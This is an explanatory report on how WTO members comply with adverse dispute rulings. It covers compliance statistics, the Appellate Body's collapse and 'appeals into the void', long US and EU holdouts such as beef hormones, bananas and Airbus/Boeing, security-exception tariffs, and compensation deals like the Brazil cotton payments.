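By then, the duty has cost Sudmark $600 million in sales over five years, none of which counts toward the sanctions. If Norland repeals the duty at the end of 2025, Sudmark will have lost $720 million in exports and blocked $120 million of trade in return. If Norland repeals it in December 2024, Sudmark cannot retaliate at all. Sanctions do not make up for past losses because the WTO's rules treat them as a temporary way to induce compliance, available only after the reasonable period has ended. Even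 while the sanctions last, Sudmark's steelmakers receive nothing, and its importers have to pay more or find other suppliers.

A government that wants to protect an industry for a few years therefore has good reason to drag out a case it expects to lose. Cases about prohibited subsidies are a partial exception, because arbitrators have sometimes allowed retaliation up to the full amount of the subsidy. In one such case, over Australian car leather, a compliance panel even required the company to repay the subsidy. *Dispute Settlement Compliance Dataset (DISCOD)* (Yildirim 2019) records that the two governments settled in 2000 on a package of tariff cuts and some repayment.

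### How often do losing members comply?

Early assessments were favourable. Wilson (2007), in *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings*, concluded that most losing members had complied. Davey, in *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement*, reports a compliance rate of 83 percent for the WTO's first ten years. Kucik and colleagues object that Davey's 2005 study of that decade, which covered 58 disputes, did not verify that the new measures achieved compliance.

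Yildirim's dataset has the same limitation. It lists more than 150 laws, regulations and other measures members adopted after losing disputes between 1995 and 2016, and marks a few disputes as non-compliance. This shows that most losers changed something, but not that they changed enough to comply. For example, Yildirim lists a 2003 EU directive as the measure that brought compliance in the dispute over hormone-treated beef, although the directive kept the import ban in place. Where Yildirim found no new law, the dataset uses the date the loser told the other members it had complied.

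Kucik and colleagues applied a stricter test to 158 rulings against members in disputes from 1995 to 2015, asking whether the government had made a tangible policy change by its deadline. Their article reports 75 such cases (48 percent) in the text, but the figures in its table add up to 72 (46 percent). States that complied took about 485 days on average, five months longer than the average deadline. The analysis of delays includes 111 rulings that states eventually carried out, 70 percent of the total.

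| Losing member | Adverse rulings | Complied on time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 26 (45%) |
| European Union | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| Canada | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| China | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| South Korea | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Japan | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| India | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| All members | 158 | 72 (46%) |

The United States and the EU together met 38 percent of their deadlines, compared with 54 percent for all other members. Economic size seems to matter. In a statistical model by Kucik and colleagues, a losing state with 90 percent of the two sides' combined GDP was about 18 percentage points less likely to comply on time than one with 50 percent. This is consistent with small economies being unable to retaliate effectively against large ones, though the model does not test that explanation directly.

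Even timely compliance does not guarantee that trade recovers. Exporters may have lost their customers during the dispute, or the government may have replaced the illegal barrier with a legal one. Several American duties on Canadian lumber ended with a 2006 agreement that restricted Canada's exports, and Yildirim counts that agreement as the measure that implemented the rulings. In *Do WTO Disputes Actually Increase Trade?*, Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc (2016) found no general rise in imports of the disputed products, but Bechtel and Sattler (2015) found that the winners' exports in the affected sector grew after a panel ruling. The evidence that rulings restore trade is therefore weaker than the evidence that they change laws.

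### Why some disputes take so much longer

In *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings*, Spilker (2012) studied 96 adverse rulings in disputes filed up to 2006. She counted a state as compliant only when the complainant officially accepted that it had complied. Her duration model estimates how each feature of a dispute changes the chance that a case still open at a given time will then end in compliance.

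Compliance came fastest in disputes about tariffs or quotas on non-agricultural goods. Compared with those disputes, the chance of compliance was 86 percent lower if a tariff or quota protected farmers, and 90 percent lower if another industry was protected by a more complex measure, such as a subsidy, a safety rule or an anti-dumping duty, which is an extra charge on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Spilker's coefficients imply that the chance was 83 percent lower if a complex measure protected farmers, much the same as for either feature alone, although she had expected these measures to last longest. Democracies did not comply significantly faster than other states, as Mitchell and Hensel also found for boundary cases.

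Spilker thinks a complainant is unlikely to accept a measure that still breaks the rules after an expensive legal fight. But a complainant can accept one if it gets something else in return. In a later dispute over clove cigarettes, Indonesia settled for an American promise about its other tobacco products, and the ban on clove cigarettes remained.

Peritz, in *Book and WTO Dispute Data*, also finds that states are less likely to comply if the affected industries have the political means to obstruct compliance. Her database records whether, when and how losing members complied, and any domestic conflicts over the rulings that she found evidence of. Kucik and colleagues adapted their compliance data from her work, so their results are not fully independent of hers. In their model, states that complied took about two and a half times as long if the ruling concerned legislation, which gives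 an industry's allies in parliament a chance to delay.

States may also be less likely to comply on time when a ruling extends precedent, meaning that the judges apply an earlier interpretation to a new area of law. Kucik and colleagues coded more than 5,500 uses of earlier decisions in Appellate Body reports and found that about a tenth were extensions of this kind. Their model predicts compliance on time in 51 percent of cases when a ruling has no extensions and in 23 percent when it has about seven, though the margin of error for the second figure runs from 3 to 43 percent. Among states that eventually complied, the predicted delay rises from about six months to twenty.

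Rulings that break new legal ground may also concern measures that are harder to give up, so the precedents may not have caused the delay. Kucik and colleagues controlled for the subject of the dispute and for the kinds of cases that reach an appeal, and the pattern remained. *Dilemmas of Delegation* (Creamer 2016) found that states complied more often and faster if the judges had accepted part of the argument for the disputed measure, but only if compliance required legislation. A government could probably cite that part of the ruling to persuade a reluctant parliament, whereas a minister who could act alone had less need of it.

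### Appeals into the void

One of the main American complaints about the Appellate Body was its use of precedent. The United States also objected that its members missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals and ruled on questions they did not need to answer. Appointments require consensus, so the United States could block them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, the first Trump administration did so as members' terms expired, and the Biden administration continued the policy. Three members must hear each appeal, and the Appellate Body has had fewer than three since 11 December 2019. The last member left in 2020.

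Governments can still file appeals, and a pending appeal blocks adoption of the panel report. Without adoption, the losing state has no duty to comply, its reasonable period for complying never begins, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. A state can do the same with a compliance panel's report.

Japan's trade ministry (METI) counted 26 such appeals up to the end of March 2025 in *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*. The parties had since settled two of them, and seven appeals from before the breakdown were also stuck. The EU filed another in November 2025, over its duties on Indonesian steel, and the United States filed one in February 2026, bringing the total to at least 28.

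The American appeal shows that a state now hardly needs a good legal case. China had challenged bonus tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate law of 2022, for clean-energy projects that used American steel and components. Naidu (2026) reports in *Into the Void* that the United States did not dispute that the bonuses broke WTO rules. It argued only that they protected public morals. The panel rejected this argument in January 2026, and the United States appealed less than a month later.

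Losing members sometimes accept a binding ruling they could have blocked. METI counts 13 disputes from 2020 to 2024 in which members adopted a panel report, down from 44 in the previous five years, and in some of those 13 the loser could have blocked the report. Governments also brought fewer cases, with requests for consultations falling from 105 to 38, while settlements and withdrawals rose from 11 to 20. New disputes rose from 10 in 2024 to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

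States eventually carried out 70 percent of earlier rulings, whereas two of the 26 blocked reports have ended in settlement. This gap is not a fair measure of the effect of binding force, because a government that appeals into the void has usually already decided not to comply, and many of the blocked cases are recent.

### The interim arrangement and the position in 2026

In April 2020 the EU and other WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants promise to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators, whose award is binding without the WTO membership having to adopt it. By February 2026 the MPIA covered 58 WTO members and nearly 60 percent of world trade, according to the EU. The United States, India and Indonesia have stayed out.

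By March 2025 parties had agreed to use the arrangement, or similar rules, in 13 disputes, but only two had ended in an arbitral award. Its main effect may be to keep parties from appealing merely to block a ruling. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* describes two disputes, over EU steel restrictions and Costa Rican limits on avocados, in which the parties had agreed to arbitrate but then accepted the panel's report. A binding award does not ensure quick compliance. Colombia lost an appeal arbitration over European frozen fries in December 2022, and the EU still considered the matter unresolved in February 2026.

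The EU's own conduct shows the limits of a voluntary system. It defends its 2025 appeal against Indonesia by pointing out that it had repeatedly offered arbitration and that Indonesia had also blocked a ruling in another case by appealing to the non-functioning Appellate Body. In 2021, the EU changed its law to let it impose sanctions if an opponent blocks a ruling this way and refuses arbitration. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. Such sanctions would restore some of the pressure on the loser, but they would lack WTO authorisation, and the target could call them illegal.

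Some winners also agree to leave a report unadopted while they negotiate. Third World Network reports that India and Taiwan have repeatedly asked WTO members to postpone a decision on a panel report from April 2023. China and Türkiye have done the same with a July 2026 report on electric vehicles.

On 24 November 2026, 132 WTO members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States again refused, saying that the Appellate Body had created obligations WTO members never accepted. Members have begun to discuss reforms, including making panel reports final, but have not agreed on any. At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States objected, which can delay the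 panel but not prevent it. If Brazil wins, the United States can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

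## Why did the United States and the European Union hold out against WTO rulings for years?

The United States and the European Union held out longest when compliance would have hurt well-organised groups at home and only a legislature, or a vote among many governments, could change the measure. Trade sanctions helped end some of these disputes, but most ended in a bargain that fell short of full compliance. The American tariffs on steel and aluminium are a separate problem, because the US government denies that WTO panels may judge them.

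| Dispute and losing side | Ruling adopted | Retaliation authorised per year | Retaliation used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone-treated beef (EU) | 1998 | $116.8 million for the United States, C$11.3 million for Canada | By both, from 1999 | Ban still in force; quota deal with the United States in 2009 |
| Bananas (EU) | 1997 | $191.4 million for the United States, $201.6 million for Ecuador | By the United States, 1999–2001 | EU changed its rules in stages; settlement in 2009 |
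| Byrd Amendment (US) | 2003 | 72 percent of the latest year's payments, for eight members | By the EU, Canada, Mexico and Japan, from 2005 | Congress repealed the law in 2006, but payments continued |
| Airbus subsidies (EU) | 2011 | $7.5 billion for the United States | 2019–2021 | Truce since 2021 |
| Boeing subsidies (US) | 2012 | $4 billion for the EU | 2020–2021 | Truce since 2021 |

### Hormone-treated beef

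American farmers give growth hormones to about two-thirds of their cattle because treated animals grow faster on less feed. The EU forbids this on its own farms and has refused to import meat from treated cattle since January 1989. *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (Johnson, 2014) traces the ban to the 1970s, when illegal use of a synthetic hormone in French veal and reports of hormonal irregularities among Italian adolescents alarmed consumers.

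The EU lost in 1998 because it had not based its ban on hormone-treated meat on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body left it free to do one, so the EU kept the ban and commissioned 17 studies to look for evidence, but it missed its deadline of 13 May 1999. That July the United States imposed duties of 100 percent on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. Canada also imposed duties, on a smaller value of goods, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

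Sanctions of this kind are meant to make the exporters they hurt lobby their own government to comply. In France, producers turned their anger on the United States instead. In August 1999, farmers who produced milk for Roquefort cheese, one of the targeted goods, wrecked a half-built McDonald's in the town of Millau.

In 2003 the EU made the ban permanent for one hormone, which its scientists considered carcinogenic, and provisional for the other five, for which they said there was too little data to estimate the risk. It then announced that it had complied. The United States replied that the studies contained nothing new and did not amount to a risk assessment. In October 2008 the Appellate Body allowed the United States to keep its sanctions and the EU to keep its ban, without settling whether the revised ban was lawful. In May 2009 the two sides agreed on a quota for hormone-free beef.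 The ban was still in force in August 2025, when the European Commission called food standards a "clear red line" in trade talks, according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025).

Johnson gives several reasons for the EU's persistence. Mad cow disease, though unrelated to hormones, had left beef producers afraid of giving customers another reason to avoid meat. Many cattle farmers also wanted protection from cheaper American beef, and governments feared job losses in farming. By comparison, the American sanctions were small, covering less than 0.1 percent of US imports from the EU in 1999.

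### Bananas

In July 1993 the EU introduced a single set of import rules that favoured bananas from former European colonies in Africa and the Caribbean over cheaper ones from Latin America. Two panels under the old GATT system ruled against European banana rules, and the EU blocked both reports. In 1996 the United States, which grows hardly any bananas for export, joined four Latin American countries in a WTO complaint, mainly on behalf of the American trading company Chiquita. The five countries won in September 1997.

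The EU revised its rules by the deadline of 1 January 1999, but a compliance panel found that they still discriminated. The United States imposed 100 percent duties on goods such as handbags and bed linen. It suspended them in July 2001, after the EU promised to replace its quotas with a simple tariff by 2006. Until then, the EU would allocate import licences in a way that suited Chiquita. The Latin American exporters then challenged the new tariff and won again. Under a settlement of December 2009, the EU agreed to lower it in steps from €176 to €114 a tonne, and the parties formally closed the dispute in 2012.

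Several groups benefited from the old rules. Some Caribbean islands depended on banana exports, and the EU had promised them access by treaty. Growers in the Canary Islands and the French Antilles wanted protection. Importers with licences could buy cheaply in Latin America and sell at high European prices. Germany, where people had eaten cheap Latin American bananas for decades, opposed the system and challenged it in the EU's court, but could not win enough votes from member governments to end it.

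Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, also won the right to retaliate but never used it. Duties on European machinery and medicines would have hurt its own economy more than the EU's.

### The Byrd Amendment

Until 2000 the US Treasury kept the money it collected from anti-dumping duties. That October Congress passed an amendment by Senator Robert Byrd, attached to a farm spending bill, that gave the money to the American companies that had supported the complaints leading to the duties. These companies could now benefit from the payments as well as from the higher price of competing imports.

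In January 2003, eleven WTO members won their case against the Byrd Amendment, a US law that paid anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties to the American companies that had supported the petitions for them. President Bush asked Congress to repeal the law, but some 70 senators urged him to defend it. The arbitrators tied the amount of retaliation to the payments, so the sums were modest. The EU and Canada imposed initial duties of 15 percent in May 2005, and Mexico and Japan also retaliated within months.

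Congress repealed the law in February 2006, three years after the ruling, in a large package of budget cuts. The Senate had passed the package by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The sanctions and the savings to the Treasury were both useful arguments for repeal. Congress also let companies keep receiving duties on goods imported before October 2007, and disputes over those duties kept the payments going for years. The law was therefore still marked as unresolved in a 2012 list of American disputes.

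### Airbus and Boeing

In October 2004 the United States complained to the WTO about European support for Airbus, above all cheap government loans for developing new planes. The EU answered with a complaint about American tax breaks and research money for Boeing. Each side won most of its case. Each then said it had complied with the ruling against it, but the other disagreed.

In 2019, arbitrators gave the United States the right to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European goods a year, the largest award in the WTO's history. In 2020, they gave the EU the right to retaliate against $4 billion of American goods. The United States imposed duties on European wine, cheese and aircraft, and the EU imposed them on American tobacco, spirits and aircraft. Businesses had paid more than $3.3 billion in duties by June 2021, when the two sides agreed to suspend them for five years, according to Rappler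 (2021).

These sanctions seem to have brought more concessions than those over beef. Washington State abolished Boeing's main tax break in 2020, before the EU could retaliate, and Airbus agreed that July to pay higher interest on French and Spanish loans. But the two sides reached a truce without any finding that either had complied. It followed a change of US president and, as Rappler reports, a shared wish to counter investment in aircraft by "non-market actors", meaning China.

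Both governments had good reason to keep the subsidies. Airbus and Boeing share most of the world market for large airliners, so a government that stopped supporting its own manufacturer would have given an advantage to the only serious rival. Each side had also sued the other, so it could use the case it brought to bargain over the one it lost.

The truce was due to expire in July 2026. The EU extended its suspension of tariffs indefinitely in June, according to UNN's *ЄС безстроково продовжив призупинення мит у торговельній суперечці між Boeing та Airbus* (2026). In July President Trump decided against new tariffs on commercial aircraft after a separate investigation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. holds off new tariffs on commercial aircraft imports* (2026). In late October, however, the American trade representative was pressing the EU for details of a $3.4 billion loan to Airbus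 from the EU's lending arm. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that this quarrel could end the truce.

### Who has to change the law?

The US response to two other defeats suggests how much domestic institutions matter. In November 2003 the United States lost a final appeal over emergency tariffs on steel, and President Bush withdrew them within a month. It had also lost a case over tax breaks for exporters in 2000, but only Congress could change the tax code. Congress repealed the main provisions in October 2004, after the EU had won the right to retaliate against $4 billion of trade and had begun to do so. Some transitional breaks stayed in place until 2006.

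In *Supplying Compliance*, Brewster and Chilton tested whether this pattern holds more widely. They started with all 113 complaints filed against the United States by the end of 2011. After merging repeated cases and removing those that the United States had won, settled or was still fighting, they were left with 37 American defeats. By early 2012 the United States had fully complied in 24 of them and not in the other 13. Full compliance took an average of 1,022 days from the start of the case. In the unresolved cases, even partial compliance took 2,254 days on average.

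When compliance required an act of Congress, the United States was 42 to 63 percentage points more likely to fail to comply fully, depending on which other factors the model included. No other factor was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Compliance was also slower. At any given time, a case that needed Congress was at least 77 percent less likely to be resolved than one the executive could settle alone. The complaining country's importance as an export market made no clear difference, which casts some doubt on the view that fear of retaliation drives American compliance.

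Brewster and Chilton explain the gap by the number of people who can block a law and by what politicians are judged on. A president has to deal with annoyed foreign governments, while a member of Congress may win votes by defying them. The difficulty of the issues probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Congress doesn't always get the harder ones. It has had to deal with a ruling about a single rum trademark, whereas the State Department could settle a heated dispute over shrimp nets and sea turtles by revising its own guidelines.

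The sample is small, and only about seven of the cases needed Congress, but the result held under most alternative classifications. A Japanese steel case that the United States lost in 2001 suggests that the original classification, if anything, counted too few cases as needing Congress. Brewster and Chilton did not count this one, yet in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) the government still promised to confer with Congress about "appropriate statutory measures". Kucik and colleagues also found that legislation delays compliance among WTO members in general.

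### Do strong industries delay compliance?

The beef, banana and aircraft disputes all suggest that influential industries can keep an illegal measure in place. Hofmann and Kim, in *The Political Economy of Compliance in WTO Disputes*, found the same pattern in almost 100 rulings adopted between 1995 and 2008. Governments took longer to comply when the protected industry had more political weight. Hofmann and Kim conclude that governments delay deliberately to keep the support of influential sectors.

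A government may break complicated trade rules without knowing it, but clarifying the law through a ruling was often not enough to end a dispute. *Dispute Settlement as Rule Clarification or Enforcement* (Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer, 2010) examined which disputes from 1995 to 2006 ended in consultations, which went on to a ruling, and which continued into a further fight over compliance. Disputes that involved powerful domestic interests were more likely to escalate at every stage. Complex disputes also tended to continue after the ruling, when the law should have been clearer.

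Brewster and Chilton, by contrast, found no significant effect of an industry's political donations on whether the United States complied. Their measure was crude because it grouped donations into thirteen broad sectors of the economy. The Byrd Amendment's main beneficiaries included makers of ball bearings and candles, whose influence would hardly show in such totals. Industries may also influence compliance mainly through Congress, in which case the estimated effect of donations would leave out much of that influence if the model already accounts for Congress.

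### When a government claims national security

In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that imports threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a case.

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that the words "which it considers" cover the whole clause, so that each government decides for itself whether an emergency exists. WTO panels have held that a government decides only what action is necessary, and that a panel can review whether there is an emergency. A panel first took this position in 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought over Russian limits on goods in transit. It reviewed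 Russia's claim of an emergency and accepted it.

On 9 December 2022, the four panels on the American tariffs reported that worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminium was not an emergency in international relations, and that the tariffs broke WTO rules. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), the United States had relied on the claim that the panels could not examine whether there was an emergency, and did not argue that there was one until its closing statements.

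The Biden administration, which had kept the tariffs, said that national security issues "cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement", as TRENDS MENA reports. In January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear the case. *National Security Disputes, Non-Violation Nullification or Impairment, and Authoritative Interpretations* (2023) quotes the United States telling other members that the appeal was not a request for the WTO to reconsider American security decisions. The appeal kept the panel reports from becoming binding, so the United States has not disobeyed a binding ruling on these tariffs.

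In December 2024 the Biden administration suggested a compromise. A country hurt by another country's security measure could bring a non-violation claim, which seeks compensation for lost trade without alleging a breach. The other government would not have to withdraw its measure or defend its reasons. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) notes that the Trump administration's March 2026 proposal leaves unclear whether this offer still stands.

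That proposal, in the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), would have WTO members declare that each government decides for itself whether its action is necessary and whether an emergency exists. A panel could then only note that a government had invoked the exception. The paper calls litigation over essential security "futile" because no ruling would change a government's mind about a measure it considers vital. The declaration would need the support of three-quarters of the members.

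The prediction has been right about the United States so far, though the US government itself controls whether it comes true. Trump raised both tariffs to 50 percent in June 2025 and extended them that August to 407 more categories of products that contain the metals, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*. The EU is now trying to lower them through a bilateral deal. If the United States still charges more than 15 percent on these European products at the end of 2026, the European Commission may suspend tariff preferences that the EU has granted in return.

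The American argument has some force. A government that really believes its survival is at stake will not change course because three trade experts disagree, and a string of ignored rulings could damage the WTO. But under the American rule, a government could remove almost any trade barrier from review by calling it a security measure. For example, the United States counted steel from Norway and Türkiye among the threats to its security, although both countries are its military allies.

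### Exceptions, or proof that compliance was optional?

On a favourable view, the long disputes were exceptions in a system that mostly worked. By 2012 the United States had fully complied in almost two-thirds of the 37 cases it had lost, and had taken no step in only three. Even in the disputes described here, the losing side usually changed something. The EU rewrote its beef and banana rules, and Congress repealed the Byrd Amendment. Both governments generally argued that they had complied or soon would, and neither declared these rulings void, as China did with the South China Sea award.

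But a count of cases gives a minor customs duty the same weight as a decade of aircraft subsidies. In many of the successful cases, an official could change the measure without upsetting anyone powerful. Where compliance was politically difficult, the largest members chose when and how far to comply, and waiting did them little harm. Kucik and colleagues found that these members also missed their deadlines more often than others did. Ecuador's experience suggests why a small country's victory was worth less, even when arbitrators awarded it more than they had awarded the United States.

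The favourable view describes the years before 2019 better. Large members could delay, but they usually suffered some loss for it, and the duty to comply remained in force until they had dealt with it. Beef is the main exception, since the EU never gave up its ban. After the Appellate Body stopped working, a losing state could escape the duty to comply by appealing, and some smaller economies did so too. China and Türkiye had responded to the American metal tariffs in 2018 with their own duties, without WTO permission. Panels ruled against both in 2023, and both appealed to the same empty Appellate Body.

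## Can a state pay instead of complying?

A state that loses at the WTO can pay to keep an illegal measure in place only if the winner agrees. On the better reading of the rules, it still has a duty to comply even if it pays. The United States paid Brazil nearly $800 million between 2010 and 2014 in a dispute over cotton subsidies. The payments averted a trade war, but other countries hurt by the subsidies had no claim to the money.

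### What the rules allow

Article 3.7 of the WTO's *Understanding* allows compensation only if the losing member cannot practicably withdraw its measure at once, and only until it does. A loser that misses its deadline must negotiate about compensation if the winner asks, but it does not have to offer any. Even if the loser compensates the winner, WTO members keep the case under surveillance until the loser complies with the ruling.

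Compensation usually means lower trade barriers on other goods. It has to be consistent with the WTO agreements, so a government that cuts a tariff for the winner generally has to cut it for every other member. The loser therefore gives up more protection, and the winner gains less because it has to share the new market. Governments can pay cash to one state alone, but they have rarely done so.

### Cotton: paying to postpone reform

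Brazil brought its case in 2002, arguing that American subsidies depressed the world price of cotton and reduced its exports. In September 2004 a panel largely agreed. The United States had to withdraw two prohibited subsidies by July 2005. These were government guarantees for loans to foreign buyers of American crops, and "Step 2" payments to exporters and textile mills that bought American cotton. The panel also ruled against several subsidies that rose when cotton prices fell, shielding farmers from the market. The United States had until September 2005 to end them or remove the harm they caused.

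Congress abolished Step 2 in 2006 but kept the main price-linked subsidies. A compliance panel ruled for Brazil in December 2007, and the United States lost its appeal the following June. Brazil asked for permission to impose $3 billion in retaliatory sanctions. In August 2009 arbitrators set formulas that gave a much lower figure, and Brazil announced sanctions of up to $829.3 million for the year starting in April 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service.

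Higher tariffs would have made imported materials more expensive for Brazil's own industry, the same problem Ecuador had faced in the banana dispute. So Brazil also asked to suspend American intellectual property rights, for example by letting local firms copy patented products. The arbitrators allowed this for retaliation above a certain threshold, which came to $268.3 million in 2010. Brazil could then threaten American drug, software and film companies that had nothing to do with cotton.

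In April 2010 Brazil agreed to hold off on retaliation if the United States paid $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growing. This was the amount the arbitrators had allowed for the price-linked subsidies. In June the two governments agreed to leave those subsidies to the next farm bill, the law that Congress passes every few years to set agricultural policy, while the United States would modify its export credit guarantees in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) called the change to the guarantees a very small concession, since most of the cotton money came through the price-linked programmes.

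The US Department of Agriculture also found a way to reduce the sanctions Brazil could impose. The arbitrators' formula for those sanctions gave heavy weight to guaranteed loans from Brazilian banks to Brazilian importers. In 2010 the department excluded Brazil and its banks from the guarantees, so the permitted sanctions fell, even though total use of the guarantee programme had grown since 2008.

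The payments ended before the farm bill passed. In September 2013 the United States cut its monthly transfer from $12.3 million to $4.9 million, citing automatic budget cuts, and in October it stopped paying altogether. By then it had paid nearly $496 million. Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack said the government had lost the legal authority to continue.

Congress finally passed the farm bill in February 2014. It excluded cotton from the price and income support available to other major crops and offered growers subsidised insurance, for which they had to pay part of the premium. Brazilian ministers doubted this was enough and recommended a new compliance panel, but the government tried negotiation first. That October the United States agreed to pay a final $300 million and to tighten its export credit guarantees further. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to challenge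 American cotton support before October 2018. IATP, an American research group that criticised the deal, called the money a "relatively paltry sum" and argued that stopping the monthly payments had strengthened the American position.

By paying, the United States delayed a substantial reform by almost four years. Congress reversed part of that reform in February 2018, when it made cotton eligible again for the main support programmes.

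#### Who paid and who benefited?

American taxpayers paid, while cotton farmers kept their old subsidies until 2014. American exporters of other goods avoided Brazilian tariffs, and owners of patents and copyrights kept their protection in Brazil. Rep. Crawford of Arkansas, a cotton-growing state, considered the final payment "well short of ideal" but cheaper than losing the trade at risk, according to his office's *U.S., Brazil Cotton Agreement Protects Trade*.

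The money went to the Brazilian Cotton Institute, which could spend it on pest control, training, equipment and similar help for growers. The 2010 deal barred it from funding research, but the 2014 deal allowed research in collaboration with American institutions only, according to USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute (WT/DS267)* (2014). Brazilian manufacturers also benefited because they avoided paying more for American supplies.

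The subsidies had lowered the world price, so they hurt every country that exported cotton. USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton* lists Benin, Chad, India, Pakistan and Australia among the third parties to the case. They could present their views to the panel, but only Brazil had sued, so only Brazil could retaliate or bargain over a payment. The arbitrators counted only Brazil's losses. The institute was allowed to fund cotton projects in sub-Saharan Africa, Haiti and parts of South America, but the poorer exporters had no right to demand such projects.

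These countries gained more from the end of Step 2 and the 2014 reform than from the fund, because any cut in subsidised American production tends to raise the price for all exporters, while the cash paid to Brazil did not raise the price for farmers in Benin.

### Music royalties

The United States made a much smaller payment in the copyright case on which it still files status reports. A 1998 law allows many American bars, restaurants and shops to play music from radio and television without paying royalties. A panel found in 2000 that this exemption broke WTO rules on intellectual property.

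The EU and the United States asked arbitrators to measure the loss and agreed in advance to accept the result, according to the WTO's award, *United States* (2001). *US – Section 110(5) Copyright Act* recounts that the EU wanted them to count all the royalties the exempt businesses would have owed if every one of them had paid. The arbitrators chose a lower figure, $1.1 million a year.

In 2003 the United States agreed to pay $3.3 million to cover three years, according to USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*. The money went to a fund for publicity campaigns and action against piracy. Composers therefore received no royalties for the use of their songs and benefited only indirectly, if at all.

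The arrangement ended in December 2004 without a change in the law, and no further payment is publicly known. If the loss has stayed at $1.1 million a year, it has since added up to about $24 million. In July 2026 the EU again asked to resolve the case "as soon as possible", according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

### The beef quota

In the 2009 settlement over hormone-treated beef, the EU kept its ban but compensated the United States with a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle. The quota was 20,000 tonnes a year for three years and 45,000 tonnes after that, according to USTR (2009). American ranchers who used hormones, whose exports the ban had stopped, gained nothing unless they stopped using them.

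Uruguay objected that the EU and the United States had agreed on compensation without considering other exporters, the Bridges Weekly Trade News Digest reported. WTO rules required the EU to open the beef quota to other suppliers. Australia, Uruguay and later Argentina used increasing amounts of it, and by 2019 the American share had fallen to about 30 percent, according to Dawn's *EU seals deal to boost US beef imports* (2019). The American beef industry had already asked its government in 2016 to bring back sanctions.

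In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for the United States, phased in over seven years. The total stayed the same, so the other suppliers had to give up part of their share. GATT rules required their consent, which the European Commission obtained in writing that May. The EU therefore compensated the United States partly at the expense of three countries that had no part in the ban.

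### Does paying end the duty to comply?

Suppose Norland's government would lose political support it values at $200 million by ending its illegal steel duty, and Sudmark would gain only $120 million. If Norland keeps the duty and pays Sudmark $150 million, both are better off than if Norland had complied. Economists call this an efficient breach. If the lost support were worth only $80 million, Norland should comply, because fully compensating Sudmark would cost $120 million.

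Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, argue that the WTO's remedies are designed to allow efficient breaches. They see trade agreements as contracts between politicians who cannot foresee every situation in which a promise will become too burdensome to keep. These politicians would want to be able to break a promise in return for fair compensation.

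Schwartz and Sykes argue that a losing state has a legal right to accept sanctions or pay compensation instead of complying. Sanctions may only match the continuing harm, so a state that is willing to bear them can break the rules indefinitely. Schwartz and Sykes reason that governments would have agreed on a heavier penalty if they had wanted to compel compliance. One of their examples is the beef ban, which may have been politically impossible for European officials to lift.

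In *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports* (2004), the trade lawyer John Jackson rejects this conclusion. He concedes that no WTO clause requires compliance as plainly as Article 94 of the UN Charter. But he argues that under the rules, compensation and sanctions are temporary, and neither is "preferred to full implementation". He adds that GATT members had long treated adopted reports as binding.

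Jackson's best evidence is Article 26, on non-violation claims. It states that the losing member does not have to withdraw its lawful measure, and that compensation can settle the dispute permanently. The drafters would have had little reason to include this exemption if losing members never had to withdraw their measures.

Schwartz and Sykes reply that "preferred" does not mean "mandatory", and that continued surveillance may simply help members check whether sanctions still match the harm. Both readings are possible, but neither explains Article 26. The limit on sanctions does not settle whether a state may pay instead of complying either. Jackson thinks governments more likely wanted the limit to keep an international body from punishing them, and a ruling can be binding even if the penalty for ignoring it is low.

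The lawyer Judith Bello wrote in 1996 that WTO rules were "simply not 'binding' in the traditional sense". Jackson quotes her later clarification that a state has not met its obligation if it pays or accepts retaliation, but has only reduced the effects of its failure.

Jackson also doubts the comparison with private contracts. When two companies settle a broken contract, they are usually the main parties affected, but WTO rules also protect traders and other countries that have no say in the settlement. Many breaches, such as violations of food safety rules, are hard to price. A right to pay would also favour rich states. Jackson accepts that governments sometimes need time to deal with a politically difficult ruling, and thinks the temporary remedies give them enough.

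#### What the cotton case suggests

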